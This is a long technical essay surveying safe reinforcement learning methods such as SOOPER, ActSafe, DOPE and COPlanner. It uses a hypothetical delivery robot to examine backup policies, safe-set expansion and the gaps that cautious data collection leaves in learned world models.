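- The backup policy stays within the budget from the usual starting states under every model that is plausible at the outset. From any state, it also incurs no more cost than the best policy would.
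- The best policy stays strictly below the budget, by however small a margin.
- Both the backup policy and the best policy choose their actions with some randomness.
- Rewards and costs have known upper limits, and each episode ends with a reset.

The main proofs also treat the reward and cost functions as known, and an appendix extends them to functions that the agent learns.

The assumption that small changes have small effects is hard to satisfy near a staircase. A few centimetres can decide whether the robot stops or falls, so the limit on how fast outcomes can change would have to be very high. Calibration also fails if the model is confident that there is a floor behind the open door when there are stairs.

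The regret bound is useful because it covers the whole learning process. The guarantees for SAILR and ActSafe cover only the final policy, and the agent may perform very badly before then. If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would reduce the average loss per episode by a factor of ten. But Γ grows with the data, and the bound guarantees that the average loss shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. Very smooth dynamics meet this condition, but rougher ones may not.

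### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and Primal-Dual, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. Additional tests included Log Barriers, which penalises policies for coming close to the limit. All methods in the main comparison started from the same backup policy.

In five simulated tasks, the backup policy had trained under the wrong dynamics. In the cart-pole task, the pole's length could differ from the one used in training, and the race car's training simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground. To make the backup cautious, Wendl and colleagues trained it on many variants of the simulator and increased the cost wherever the variants disagreed. SOOPER then stayed within the constraint on all five tasks, and on each it earned about as much reward as,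 or more than, any other method that stayed within the constraint.

A policy counted as staying within the constraint if its average cost over 128 trajectories did, so individual trajectories may have exceeded it. The theorem concerns discounted costs, but the measured costs were undiscounted sums.

A vision task tested whether SOOPER works without direct access to the state. The agent had to swing up the pole using three small greyscale images at a time, and its world model predicted the output of a pretrained image network. SOOPER came close to the best possible performance. Wendl and colleagues report that every other method they compared broke the constraint at some point during learning.

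The backup policy can also be trained on recorded data. For PointGoal1, the navigation task from the SPOWL table, Wendl and colleagues trained one on 2 million transitions, using MOPO's uncertainty penalty and a constraint on cost. SOOPER improved on this policy while staying within the constraint, and outperformed all the other methods.

The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions per second and delays in steering and position measurements. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre counted more toward the constraint at higher speeds, and leaving the arena also counted. The backup policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five training runs, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the backup's reward and stayed within the constraint throughout.

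Wendl and colleagues repeated the test with a backup policy trained on 25,000 real transitions, or about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without breaking the constraint. The tests on the car show that the method can cope with real delays and noise. But avoiding three tyres in a fixed arena is much simpler than avoiding people in a corridor, and someone could reset the car after every episode.

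The simulated agents also stayed within the constraint when Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to controls that range from −1 to 1, a kind of noise the proofs do not cover. This result suggests that a cautious backup leaves some margin for at least mild violations of the assumptions.

### What the backup policy has to know

The simplest backup policy stops the agent. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with a hand-written braking policy and with a trained backup policy, on a version of PointGoal1 in which the goal was half as wide. When the exploring policy started from the trained policy, braking kept the agent within the constraint, but the agent learned more slowly than with the trained backup. When the exploring policy started from scratch, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either backup. A good backup policy therefore provides a starting point for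 exploration as well as protection.

A conservative policy does not have to be good at the task. On PointGoal2, Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from three backup policies that differed in caution and initial reward. All three runs reached the best performance without breaking the constraint.

The backup policy must be able to cope wherever the best policy goes, so the proof requires it to be at least as safe as the best policy from every state. Suppose the exploring policy could learn to use the goods lift without touching anyone, but the backup policy has never had to leave a lift. If the backup took over inside, it would block the door and cause an expected 0.05 collisions, five times the budget. The safety test assumes that the backup takes over after the next action, so it rejects the step into the lift. More data cannot change this, because the estimate is already correct. The robot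 will never use the lift unless the designer improves the backup policy.

The designer therefore has to decide in advance which situations the backup policy must handle, and premise 4 holds only for the situations the designer has prepared for. For the delivery robot, the preparation might use a simulator built from the building's floor plan, with random variations in friction, door positions and the movement of people. Such a simulator can produce a policy that is cautious about slippery floors and crowds before the robot has driven at all. However, if the floor plan leaves out the stairwell, none of the variations will contain a drop, and the backup policy may itself drive the robot through the open door.

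## How far a cautious agent can widen what it may safely do

A backup policy can get the delivery robot working safely, but its designer will want it to improve. Premise 5 is that the cautious policy gathers enough data for this. Whether a cautious agent can eventually behave well depends on how far it can extend the range of policies it knows to be safe.

### How the safe set grows

The safe set consists of the policies that the agent can currently show will stay within the cost budget. It starts small because the agent has little data. Many policies outside it are harmless, and the best policy may be one of them, but the agent can't tell yet.

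In the crowded corridors of the previous section, driving at 0.5 metres per second causes 0.008 collisions per trip under the worst plausible model, against a budget of 0.01. Suppose the designer knows that each extra 0.1 metres per second adds at most 0.004 collisions. The unused 0.002 then allows speeds of up to 0.55. After a few hundred trips, the data rule out the models that predict the most collisions, and the worst plausible figure at 0.5 falls to 0.004. The robot may now drive at up to 0.65. Trips at that speed reduce the uncertainty there, and the safe set grows again.

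ActSafe's theory uses the same kind of rule. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where P(π′) is the expected cost of π′ under the worst plausible model, d is the budget, and D limits how much more π could cost than π′. D has to allow for the effect of a different action on every later state, so it is very strict. If two policies' actions differ by Δ at every step of a T-step episode, D includes a term T²CLΔ/σ. Here C is the highest cost per step, L limits how fast the next state can change with the action, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 1,000 steps, a budget of 25, C = L = 1 and σ = 0.1, Δ can be at most 2.5 millionths, even if π′ costs nothing.

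As and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is hard to implement when states and actions are continuous. Their working version drops the neighbour π′ and tests each policy directly against the worst plausible model.

Expansion means gathering data that let the agent show that more policies are safe. It differs from exploitation, which uses the policy that currently looks best, and from exploration in search of higher reward. Suppose that driving at 0.55 metres per second uses more battery than 0.5 and earns slightly less, while 0.8 would fit another delivery into every shift. An agent that only maximises reward has no reason to drive at 0.55. But without data from 0.55, it may never be able to show that 0.8 is safe. As and colleagues point out that exploration methods designed to maximise reward do not address this need.

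Expansion also needs a policy to start from. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which, so no method of choosing can guarantee a good result. A robot facing two unmarked doors, one of which hides a staircase, has the same problem unless somebody has told it what is behind at least one of them.

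### ActSafe's two phases

ActSafe first spends a fixed number of episodes expanding its safe set. During these episodes, it uses optimistic estimates of how much it could learn from a policy and pessimistic estimates of how unsafe the policy could be. It then turns to the task and looks for the highest reward within the safe set.

The theorem for ActSafe has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget. And after enough episodes, the agent can pick a policy whose return is within ε of the best policy in the *reachable safe set*. This set begins with the initial safe policies. Each of H rounds then adds every policy π that has a neighbour π′ already in the set with

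C(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d − ε,

where C(π′) is the true expected cost of π′. It therefore contains what H rounds of expansion could reach if the agent knew the dynamics almost perfectly. The theorem says nothing about the policies beyond it.

The number of episodes required can be very large. It grows with T⁶/ε², so doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by at least 64, and halving ε multiplies it by at least 4. But this is a worst-case figure, and in the simplest experiments ten episodes were enough to learn a useful model.

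### Two safe regions with a dangerous one between them

Being limited to the reachable set matters most when the safe policies form separate regions. Suppose an automatic door on the robot's route closes on a timer. At speeds up to 0.6 metres per second, the robot arrives after the door has closed and waits for it to reopen. It earns up to 6 points per trip and causes at most 0.009 collisions. Between 0.6 and 1.1 metres per second, the door closes on the robot and knocks it into people, causing 0.2 collisions per trip. Above 1.1, the robot gets through in time, earns 8 points and causes 0.003 collisions.

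If the robot starts at 0.4 metres per second, its safe set grows to nearly 0.6 and then stops. More trips at these speeds cannot expand it, because they only confirm that going slightly faster would be dangerous. Driving at 1.2 is well within the budget, but no policy in the safe set is close enough to establish that. The robot therefore forgoes 2 points on every trip. The theorem still holds, because 6 points is the best result in the reachable set.

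The designer can solve the problem by supplying a second starting policy, for example by having someone steer the robot through the door at 1.2 metres per second. The safe set can then grow from both policies.

The world model offers another way to reach the fast policy. ActSafe's working version does not require a safe neighbour, so it can accept the fast policy as soon as every plausible model predicts a clean passage. Data on the door's timing and on fast driving in empty corridors might be enough. An imagination policy that explores boldly could find this manoeuvre without the robot ever driving at the speeds in between. The robot would then rely on its model for something it has never done, so its safety would depend on whether the set of plausible models includes the true one.

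### What the experiments found

In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the error in each prediction and work well with small datasets. The test systems were a pendulum with a limit on how fast it could swing and a cart-pole with a limit on how far the cart could move. The agents explored for ten episodes without a task, then used the learned model to plan how to swing the pole upright.

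ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring. The constraints were broken by a version of ActSafe without pessimism, which relied on the model's average prediction, and by OPAX, which seeks out uncertain states without regard for safety. Both ended with higher rewards than ActSafe, so caution reduced reward even in these simple tasks.

The next tests used camera images and an ensemble of neural world models. The main ones were navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA but incurred much lower costs. LAMBDA is an earlier agent with a world model and a cost constraint but no expansion phase. ActSafe's lower costs depended on its log-barrier optimisation method as well as its pessimism. When As and colleagues replaced that method with LAMBDA's, the agent no longer stayed within the constraint.

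They also made three of the navigation tasks harder by removing most of the hints in the reward. On these tasks, ActSafe did much better than a version that gathered data only to earn the task reward, while exceeding the constraint only once. This is the best evidence that a separate expansion phase helps.

Caution can even speed up learning. On a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, a million steps of exploration were enough for ActSafe, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had a smaller region to search, and the rewards lay inside it. In the automatic door example, the reward lies outside the region, so the same restriction would keep the agent from ever finding it.

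In the image-based tests, As and colleagues gave every agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps without penalties for unsafe behaviour, because a neural network with random initial weights cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. They note that the warm-up is less than 5 per cent of the data and that a designer could collect it under supervision. It is still a large concession, since it lasts 200 full episodes. At ten decisions per second, the delivery robot would drive for five and a half hours before it began to act cautiously. The warm-up replaces the initial safe policy in the theory and gives the model examples of the accidents that the agent must later avoid. These results therefore show that an agent can remain fairly safe once it has experienced danger. They are weaker evidence for premise 5, since a cautious policy did not gather all the data.

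A simulator can replace the warm-up. In one test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of the environment and then moved to another with different motors or floor friction. Pessimism was crucial for staying safe after the move, although it sometimes reduced the reward.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

ActSafe is designed to find only the best policy it can reach safely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that must do better than that. The agent is never reset, and its environment can follow any computable probability distribution.

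Let V_π(h) be the expected discounted reward of the agent's policy after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V*(hₜ) − V_π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1,

where hₜ is the history up to step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to 0. Both definitions compare the agent with what is still possible. A robot at the bottom of a staircase with broken wheels counts as optimal, because no policy could do any better from there.

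The theorem for strong optimality has two premises:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- In the true environment, the agent's value does not approach 1, so it never settles into near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

It follows that the agent tries every computable plan infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such as standing at the top of the stairs. Suppose it carried out some plan from there only five times. A second environment could be identical to the real one, except that a sixth attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both, so it would behave the same in both. In the second environment it would keep passing up a value of 1 for something lower, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. But the definition covers every computable environment,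 so the agent must make a sixth attempt and, by the same reasoning, a seventh, and so on.

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation recurs forever and, each time, following the same computable plan for a fixed number of steps causes the event with probability greater than a fixed ε above 0. After N separate attempts, the probability that the event has not happened is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000. Since the agent never stops trying, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

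If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or eventually unable to destroy itself. In the second case, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. A similar theorem covers weak optimality, for situations that make up a lasting share of all steps.

The word "incapacitated" is stronger than the proof supports. Cohen and colleagues concede that it does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before none of its actions could lead to destruction. That judgement about the world is plausible for a robot that moves around a building, but it is not part of the proof.

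The demand for optimality in every computable environment is the easier premise to give up. It requires the robot to keep trying harmful actions, such as falling down the stairs, in case the next attempt brings endless reward. The theorem doesn't apply to ActSafe because ActSafe assumes that similar actions have similar effects and doesn't guarantee finding the best policy in every environment. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can also fall outside the theorem. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. After the second action has failed at step 100, trying it again is worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent stops trying it.

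### Aiming only to match a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest goal. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing safe program, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. Otherwise it takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's. The probability that it hands over control falls to 0 over time, because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn.

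In a simulated grid of 100 cells, some containing permanent traps, the mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Its guarantee covers only exploration, and Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from its observations.

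Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that danger with a pessimistic agent. The agent takes its most probable models, enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. With enough pessimism, it will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. It also matches the mentor's value in the long run. The result proves that such an agent is possible in principle, but the calculations are intractable in general, so it does not provide a practical design for a robot.

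The protection applies to useful events as well as harmful ones. A robot pessimistic enough never to be the first down the stairs may also never be the first into the goods lift, so its mentor would have to take the lift before the robot could learn to use it.

Plaut and colleagues have a different objection to asymptotic optimality, which is that an agent can satisfy it even after a disaster. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so a robot that breaks on the first day keeps falling further behind the mentor. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proved that in general an agent must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It also found an exception for mentors whose behaviour is simple enough that an agent could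 learn it if there were no danger.

The 2025 paper extends the exception from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, but it allows infinitely many states and requires no resets. Both the average loss per step and the rate of requests for help then fall toward 0, though the bound on the loss falls very slowly. If n numbers describe the state, the bound on total loss over T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a robot described by two position coordinates, heading and speed, n is 4, and halving the bound on average loss takes 1,024 times as many steps. With n = 10, it takes about 4 million times as many.

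### What caution costs when every episode starts afresh

The outlook is much better if the agent returns to its starting point after every episode. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, study environments with finite numbers of states and actions. The designer supplies a baseline policy whose expected cost d₀ is known and lies below the budget d. At first the agent only runs the baseline. Once it has enough data, it chooses policies that look good under optimistic assumptions about the reward and the dynamics, but it adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost. With high probability, every policy it runs stays within the budget. Up to constants and logarithms, the total reward it loses over K episodes is at most

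SH³√(AK)/(d − d₀),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and the comparison is with the best safe policy overall, not just the best in a reachable region.

The margin d − d₀ limits how much the agent can experiment. With a budget of 0.01 collisions per trip, a baseline that causes 0.002 leaves a margin of 0.008, and one that causes 0.009 leaves 0.001. In the second case, the bound on lost reward is 8 times as high, and the initial period with only the baseline is 64 times as long. In Bura and colleagues' two small simulations, however, the agent lost slightly less reward with less cautious baselines, perhaps because they did better at the task while the agent relied on them.

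*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces H³ to H^2.5 with an algorithm called DOPE+. When the margin is a fixed share of H, the new bound is only √S times the least that any method can lose in the worst case, even without a safety constraint, so by this measure the constraint adds very little loss. But the bounds omit large constants. DOPE+'s penalty for uncertainty includes a term of at least 10,000H²S² divided by the number of visits to a state and action. With 100 states and 10 steps, a state and action would need about 10 billion visits before this term fell to 1, the highest possible cost of a step.

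In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) study an agent that explores without a task, as ActSafe does in its first phase, and must then find a near-optimal policy for any reward. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the number of episodes depends on H, S, A and the required accuracy in the same way as in the best result without safety constraints.

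When they write "nearly" in their title, they treat the safety margin as a constant. This margin, m, is the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, and the bound also contains a factor of 1/m². They scale costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. With a budget of 0.01, m is at most 0.01, so the factor is at least 10,000.

This agent can learn about every policy, while ActSafe can get stuck on the wrong side of the automatic door, because the budget limits only the expected cost and the proof uses mixtures of policies. Suppose the baseline causes 0.002 collisions per trip and driving at 0.8 metres per second causes 0.2. A robot that drives at 0.8 on a random 4 per cent of its trips and otherwise follows the baseline causes about 0.01 on average, which is within the budget. Even if the robot knows nothing about a policy and must assume the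 highest possible cost of 1, it can try that policy on about one trip in 125. It can therefore test the fast passage through the door without first showing that the speeds in between are safe.

By the same arithmetic, the constraint allows the robot to drive through the open stairwell door on one trip in 125. Every trip would satisfy the constraint in expectation, even one in which the robot falls. The proof assumes that after a fall, the robot begins the next trip undamaged at its starting point.

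## What cautious data collection leaves unlearned

Premise 5 requires both that the safe set grow and that the data keep the world model accurate enough for the imagination policy to continue improving. The evidence on the second requirement is less favourable, because a world model learns a great deal from the mistakes of the policy that trains in it, and a cautious data-gathering policy is designed to prevent those mistakes.

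### How acting on an error removes it

Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that the robot can take the corner by the kitchen at 1.5 metres per second, but the real robot skids into the wall above 1.2. The imagination policy soon learns to take the corner at 1.5, because this saves time in the model. If the same policy also drives the real robot, it hits the wall on one of its next trips. The collision enters the dataset, the model's prediction changes, and the policy learns to slow down. Researchers call this self-correction. It doesn't require anyone to know where the error is, because the policy favours actions the model overrates and therefore tries them on the real robot.

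Suppose a cautious policy never drives the robot faster than 0.8 metres per second. A thousand more trips would improve the world model's predictions for speeds up to 0.8 but provide no data at 1.5. The imagination policy keeps practising the fast corner and may learn longer routes that depend on that corner.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent corrects an overestimate by exploiting it, as in the corner example. It corrects an underestimate, such as the robot's low estimate of the goods lift, only by exploring. A cautious policy that gathers data for a bolder one corrects neither kind of error in the bolder policy's estimates, except by accident.

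Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much it matters whether an agent gathers its own data, using a design borrowed from psychology. In 1963, Held and Hein coupled the movements of two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one decided where to go. Only the kitten that decided developed adequate vision. Ostrovski and colleagues paired two agents in a similar way. One played Atari games, and both learned from its experience, using identical batches of data in the same order. The agents differed only in their random starting weights, yet the passive one generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, averaged over 57 games.

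Another version is closer to what a designer might do with a cautious robot. Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent for part of its training budget and then copied it. The original stopped learning and only gathered data, while the copy kept learning from that data. Although the copy started with the same trained policy that gathered its data, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

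### Passive agents with a world model

Those agents had no world model, and a model might be expected to escape the problem. The laws of motion are the same whoever is driving, so data from one policy ought to serve another. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested this with DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks. Eighteen were movement and balancing tasks, eight were robot-arm tasks, and five were simplified Atari games. They compared three agents, usually over three training runs each:

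- The active agent gathered its own data for a million steps, as DreamerV3 normally does.
- The passive agent had the active agent's complete dataset from the start and added nothing to it.
- The tandem agent received the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, but began with different random weights.

The active agent generally did best and the tandem agent did worst. The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first because it had successful episodes to learn from immediately, but on several tasks its performance later became erratic or fell. The passive agent did well throughout on the simplified Space Invaders.

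One example of how the failure develops is a maze task in which the agent has to move a ball from one corner to the opposite one. Only the active agent learned to do it. Chen, Shi and colleagues counted how often the dataset covered each place along the agents' final paths. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive one and 37 for the tandem one. Both offline agents had gone to places where their models had little data.

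The offline agents started heading the wrong way before they reached unfamiliar places, in parts of the maze that their models knew well. Chen, Shi and colleagues explain that the policies had learned to exploit errors in the models' imagined experience, which were never exposed because the agents didn't try those policies in the real maze during training. Once an agent reached an unfamiliar place, its model represented the situation incorrectly, which led to another bad action and an even less familiar place. At one point, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when the ball was far away.

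The critics showed the same gap between imagination and reality. In the offline agents, they kept predicting high returns from the starting state even though the real episodes scored poorly, so a designer who watched only the imagined returns would not have noticed the problem.

### A good model for one policy can mislead another

To test whether the world model caused the tandem agent's weaker performance, Chen, Shi and colleagues gave that agent an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step, so that only the policies differed. The tandem agent then did almost as well as the active one on a hopping task, but a large gap remained on a task with a four-legged robot. A model that keeps learning from one policy's mistakes can help a second policy that never acts, but how much it helps depends on the task.

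They also gave a passive agent the active agent's final model and kept the model fixed. This brought no such benefit, even though the model had worked well for the active agent. They suggest that correction may have to continue for as long as the policy is changing, which further experiments could check.

For premise 5, this means that a cautious policy's data can make the model accurate for everything that policy does without making it safe to train a bolder policy in the model. Even if the designer verified that accuracy on new cautious trips, the bolder policy would still reach the model's remaining errors, and the value-gap bound depends on the error where the bolder policy would go.

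Chen, Shi and colleagues split the active agent's dataset at the halfway point and treated the second half, which consisted mainly of successful episodes, as expert data. Passive agents trained only on this half generally did worse than those trained on an equally large mixture of early and late episodes. An expert repeats a few good solutions, so its data contain little about what happens after a small deviation. In the maze, however, the active agent had solved the task so early that its later episodes were repetitive, and an agent trained on the early half alone eventually did better than one trained on the mixture.

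A cautious data-gathering policy can cover as narrow a range of situations as an expert does, even if it is less skilled. The delivery robot's backup policy might drive down the middle of every corridor at the same speed for 500 hours. The model would then have learned very little about driving 30 centimetres from the wall, which the imagination policy might try on its first day.

Broader data reduced the problem. When Plan2Explore collected the data by seeking model disagreement, passive agents generally did better than the task policy that had trained alongside the explorer. On some tasks they matched an active agent that pursued the task. But pure exploration also filled the dataset with irrelevant behaviour, and on two hard tasks, four-legged running and picking up objects, the results were much worse than with task data. Adding a bonus for disagreement to the task reward could do better.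 The best weight for the bonus was 0.5 on one task and 0.9 on two others, so a designer would have to tune it.

### How much of its own experience an agent needs

If a passive agent fails because its data lacks its own mistakes, adding a few might fix the problem. Chen, Shi and colleagues let the agent act for 2,000 steps at regular intervals and added the results to its dataset. With 10 per cent self-collected data, it matched the active agent's performance. One per cent was too little, and on some tasks it made training unstable or gave worse results than adding none. The researchers suspect performance rose after each small batch of new data, then fell as the model overfitted to the old data.

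They also tried collecting data only when the agent strayed into unfamiliar states. Every 5,000 steps the agent ran four test episodes and calculated

novelty ratio = model's loss on the test episodes / model's loss on the stored data.

If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent acted for another 2,000 steps and kept the data. This version added only 5.67 per cent on average and performed about as well as the one with 10 per cent. Two tasks required no additions, while one reaching task required 20.31 per cent.

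These percentages leave out the test episodes. In a task with 500-step episodes, running four episodes at each of 200 checks takes 400,000 real steps, about seven times the roughly 57,000 that the agent added to its dataset on an average task. Chen, Shi and colleagues note that the checks could be less frequent and that a test without real episodes would be preferable. The extra steps matter little in a simulator, but in an office building an untested policy would control the robot during all of them.

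The remedy therefore reduces the protection that separation was meant to provide. If the delivery robot's dataset holds 500 hours of cautious driving, adding 10 per cent means the imagination policy drives for 50 hours. Under the novelty ratio, the robot also does more of this driving when the model predicts the policy's behaviour poorly.

SOOPER partly solves this problem. Its exploring policy controls the robot until the safety test switches to the backup policy, so the data include many of the exploring policy's mistakes before they become dangerous. For example, if the model overrates a corner that is slow but safe, the robot takes the corner and the new data correct the error. The model can still overrate actions that the safety test always blocks, because the robot never tries them.

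Chen, Shi and colleagues' experiments do not show how well this works, because none of the policies that gathered their data had a safety constraint. The active agents were allowed to crash, and the datasets included those crashes. A constrained policy would probably leave larger gaps, and 10 per cent might not be enough if a safety test removed the riskiest actions from it.

### What demonstrations leave out on a real robot

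Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found related evidence on hardware in *PlayWorld*, where they trained world models that generate video of a robot arm handling objects. Most such models learn from demonstrations that people recorded to teach a task, so their training data contains many successful grasps and few failures. Yin and colleagues found that their predictions are heavily biased towards success. Small errors at the moment of contact grow until the generated video shows the arm completing a task that the real arm would have failed.

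The alternative was to let the robot play. One AI model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as pushing or stacking an object, and another tries to carry it out. Slightly odd wording in the instructions makes the robot's behaviour more varied. The robot also misses objects, drops them and knocks them over, and play is meant to produce these mistakes. A simple filter limits how far each joint can move and keeps the arm within a conservative workspace. When an object moves towards the edge, the system instructs the robot to bring it back. The robot could run for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight.

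The model trained on six hours of robot play predicted images that looked closer to the real ones than those from the model trained on six hours of demonstrations. Its error was only about 2 per cent lower for successful grasps, but about 18 per cent lower for missed grasps and 13 to 14 per cent lower for sliding, slipping and colliding objects. A policy that practised in a model trained on play data improved its real-world success rate by up to 65 per cent.

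Yin and colleagues did not compare different degrees of caution, so the experiment is indirect evidence about premise 5. But it shows that a policy can limit harm without avoiding uncertainty. The filter restricts where and how far the arm can move, and within those limits the robot can fail any number of times. This works because the designers could say in advance that nothing inside the workspace mattered much. For the delivery robot, the equivalent might be an empty storeroom with padded walls, where it could learn how it skids but nothing about people or stairs.

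### Cautious in imagination, exploratory in reality

In COPlanner, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a single scoring rule produces both the caution in imagination and the boldness in reality. Before each action, the policy suggests a handful of candidates. The planner imagines a few steps after each one and scores it by

total predicted reward + α × total ensemble disagreement.

The agent takes the candidate with the highest score. α is positive in the real environment and negative in imagined rollouts. In the tests with MBPO, the planner compared five candidates over five steps, with α = 1 in the real environment and α = −2 in imagined rollouts.

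The earlier choice between the carpeted corridor and the polished stone shows the effect. The corridor had a predicted reward of 9.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and the stone had 9.5 and 4. With α = −2 the scores are 8.6 and 1.5, so the imagined robot takes the corridor. With α = 1 they are 9.2 and 13.5, so the real robot takes the stone. With a cautious data-gathering policy, the real robot took the corridor and the imagined robot took the stone.

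Looking several steps ahead matters because an action with a reliable immediate outcome can still lead somewhere unfamiliar. Most of the benefit disappeared when the planner looked only one step ahead. Looking seven or nine steps ahead was slightly worse than looking five, perhaps because nearly every candidate had reached an uncertain region by then.

COPlanner raised MBPO's final performance by an average of 16.9 per cent on one set of simulated control tasks and 32.8 per cent on another. With DreamerV3, it raised performance on tasks with camera images by 9.6 per cent, and the agent needed less than half as many real steps. But on a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, plain DreamerV3 scored 815 after a million steps and COPlanner scored 788. COPlanner also lengthened training on the image tasks from 13.1 hours to 17.9.

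Wang and colleagues also tested bold exploration in reality and caution in imagination separately, over eight training runs. Bold exploration brought large gains. Caution in imagination brought smaller ones and could be harmful on the image tasks. In one run on the sparse cart-pole task, the agent never learned an effective policy, and learning on a hopping task was slower at first. Combining the two worked best. Most of the benefit therefore came from bold real-world exploration, which a cautious real-world policy gives up.

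Wang and colleagues favour exploring states that are both uncertain and highly rewarded. They argue against exploring everything because that yields many poor samples, such as different ways for a robot to fall. But a designer worried about a robot falling on stairs needs those samples, because the model must predict falls before an imagination policy can learn to avoid them.

### When a cautious policy gathers enough

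Imitation learning should be the easiest setting for a cautious data-gathering policy, because demonstrations already show where the agent needs to go. *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models* presents CMIL, which trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Inside the world model, CMIL rewards the agent for behaving like the expert and penalises it for ensemble disagreement. The resulting policy also collects the real data.

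With 10 to 20 demonstrations per task, CMIL came close to expert performance after about 250,000 real steps, whereas earlier methods typically trained for around a million. CMIL was also the only method in the comparison to learn a task in which a robotic hand rotates two balls around each other.

In *MOTO*, Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues obtained similar results with an agent that also received rewards. The agent first learned from recorded data and then gathered more, using the same policy that it trained under an uncertainty penalty throughout. In a simulated kitchen, it completed four manipulations in a row in 90.5 per cent of attempts, although no recording showed all four. It did worse without the penalty. An agent that avoids uncertainty can therefore learn a task that its recordings never show in full, if they show the task's parts.

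These results support premise 5 for tasks that good demonstrations nearly cover, but they do not show what happens when something pushes the agent off the demonstrated path.

### The coverage argument for a separate explorer

RECON, which Chen, Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from this gap. They distinguish between deciding which of the model's predictions are safe to use and deciding which missing data to collect. CMIL's penalty addresses the first problem, but the policy trained with that penalty also gathers the data, so it leaves the uncertain regions around the expert's path largely unvisited.

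Their theorem makes the point precisely. Let ε₀ be the model's average error on ordinary trips, and ε₁ its average error on trips that begin after a disturbance. Then

ε₁ ≤ κε₀,

where κ is the largest ratio between how often disturbed and ordinary trips visit any given state and action. Suppose the delivery robot spends 0.01 per cent of its ordinary driving in a certain alcove, but 20 per cent of its time there after somebody has pushed it aside. This makes κ at least 2,000. An average error of 0.0001 on ordinary trips then allows an error of 0.2 after a push. If ordinary trips never enter the alcove, κ is infinite, and perfect predictions on every ordinary trip put no limit on the error there.

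RECON therefore adds its explorer to a main policy with CMIL's objective. The two share a world model and a dataset, but uncertainty has opposite effects on their rewards:

main policy's reward = D − αU
explorer's reward = D + βUG

D is the discriminator's score for how expert-like the behaviour is, and U is the disagreement among ten models. Both α and β are 10. G is a recoverability score between 0 and 1. Recoverability here means that the main policy could return from the explorer's position to expert-like behaviour.

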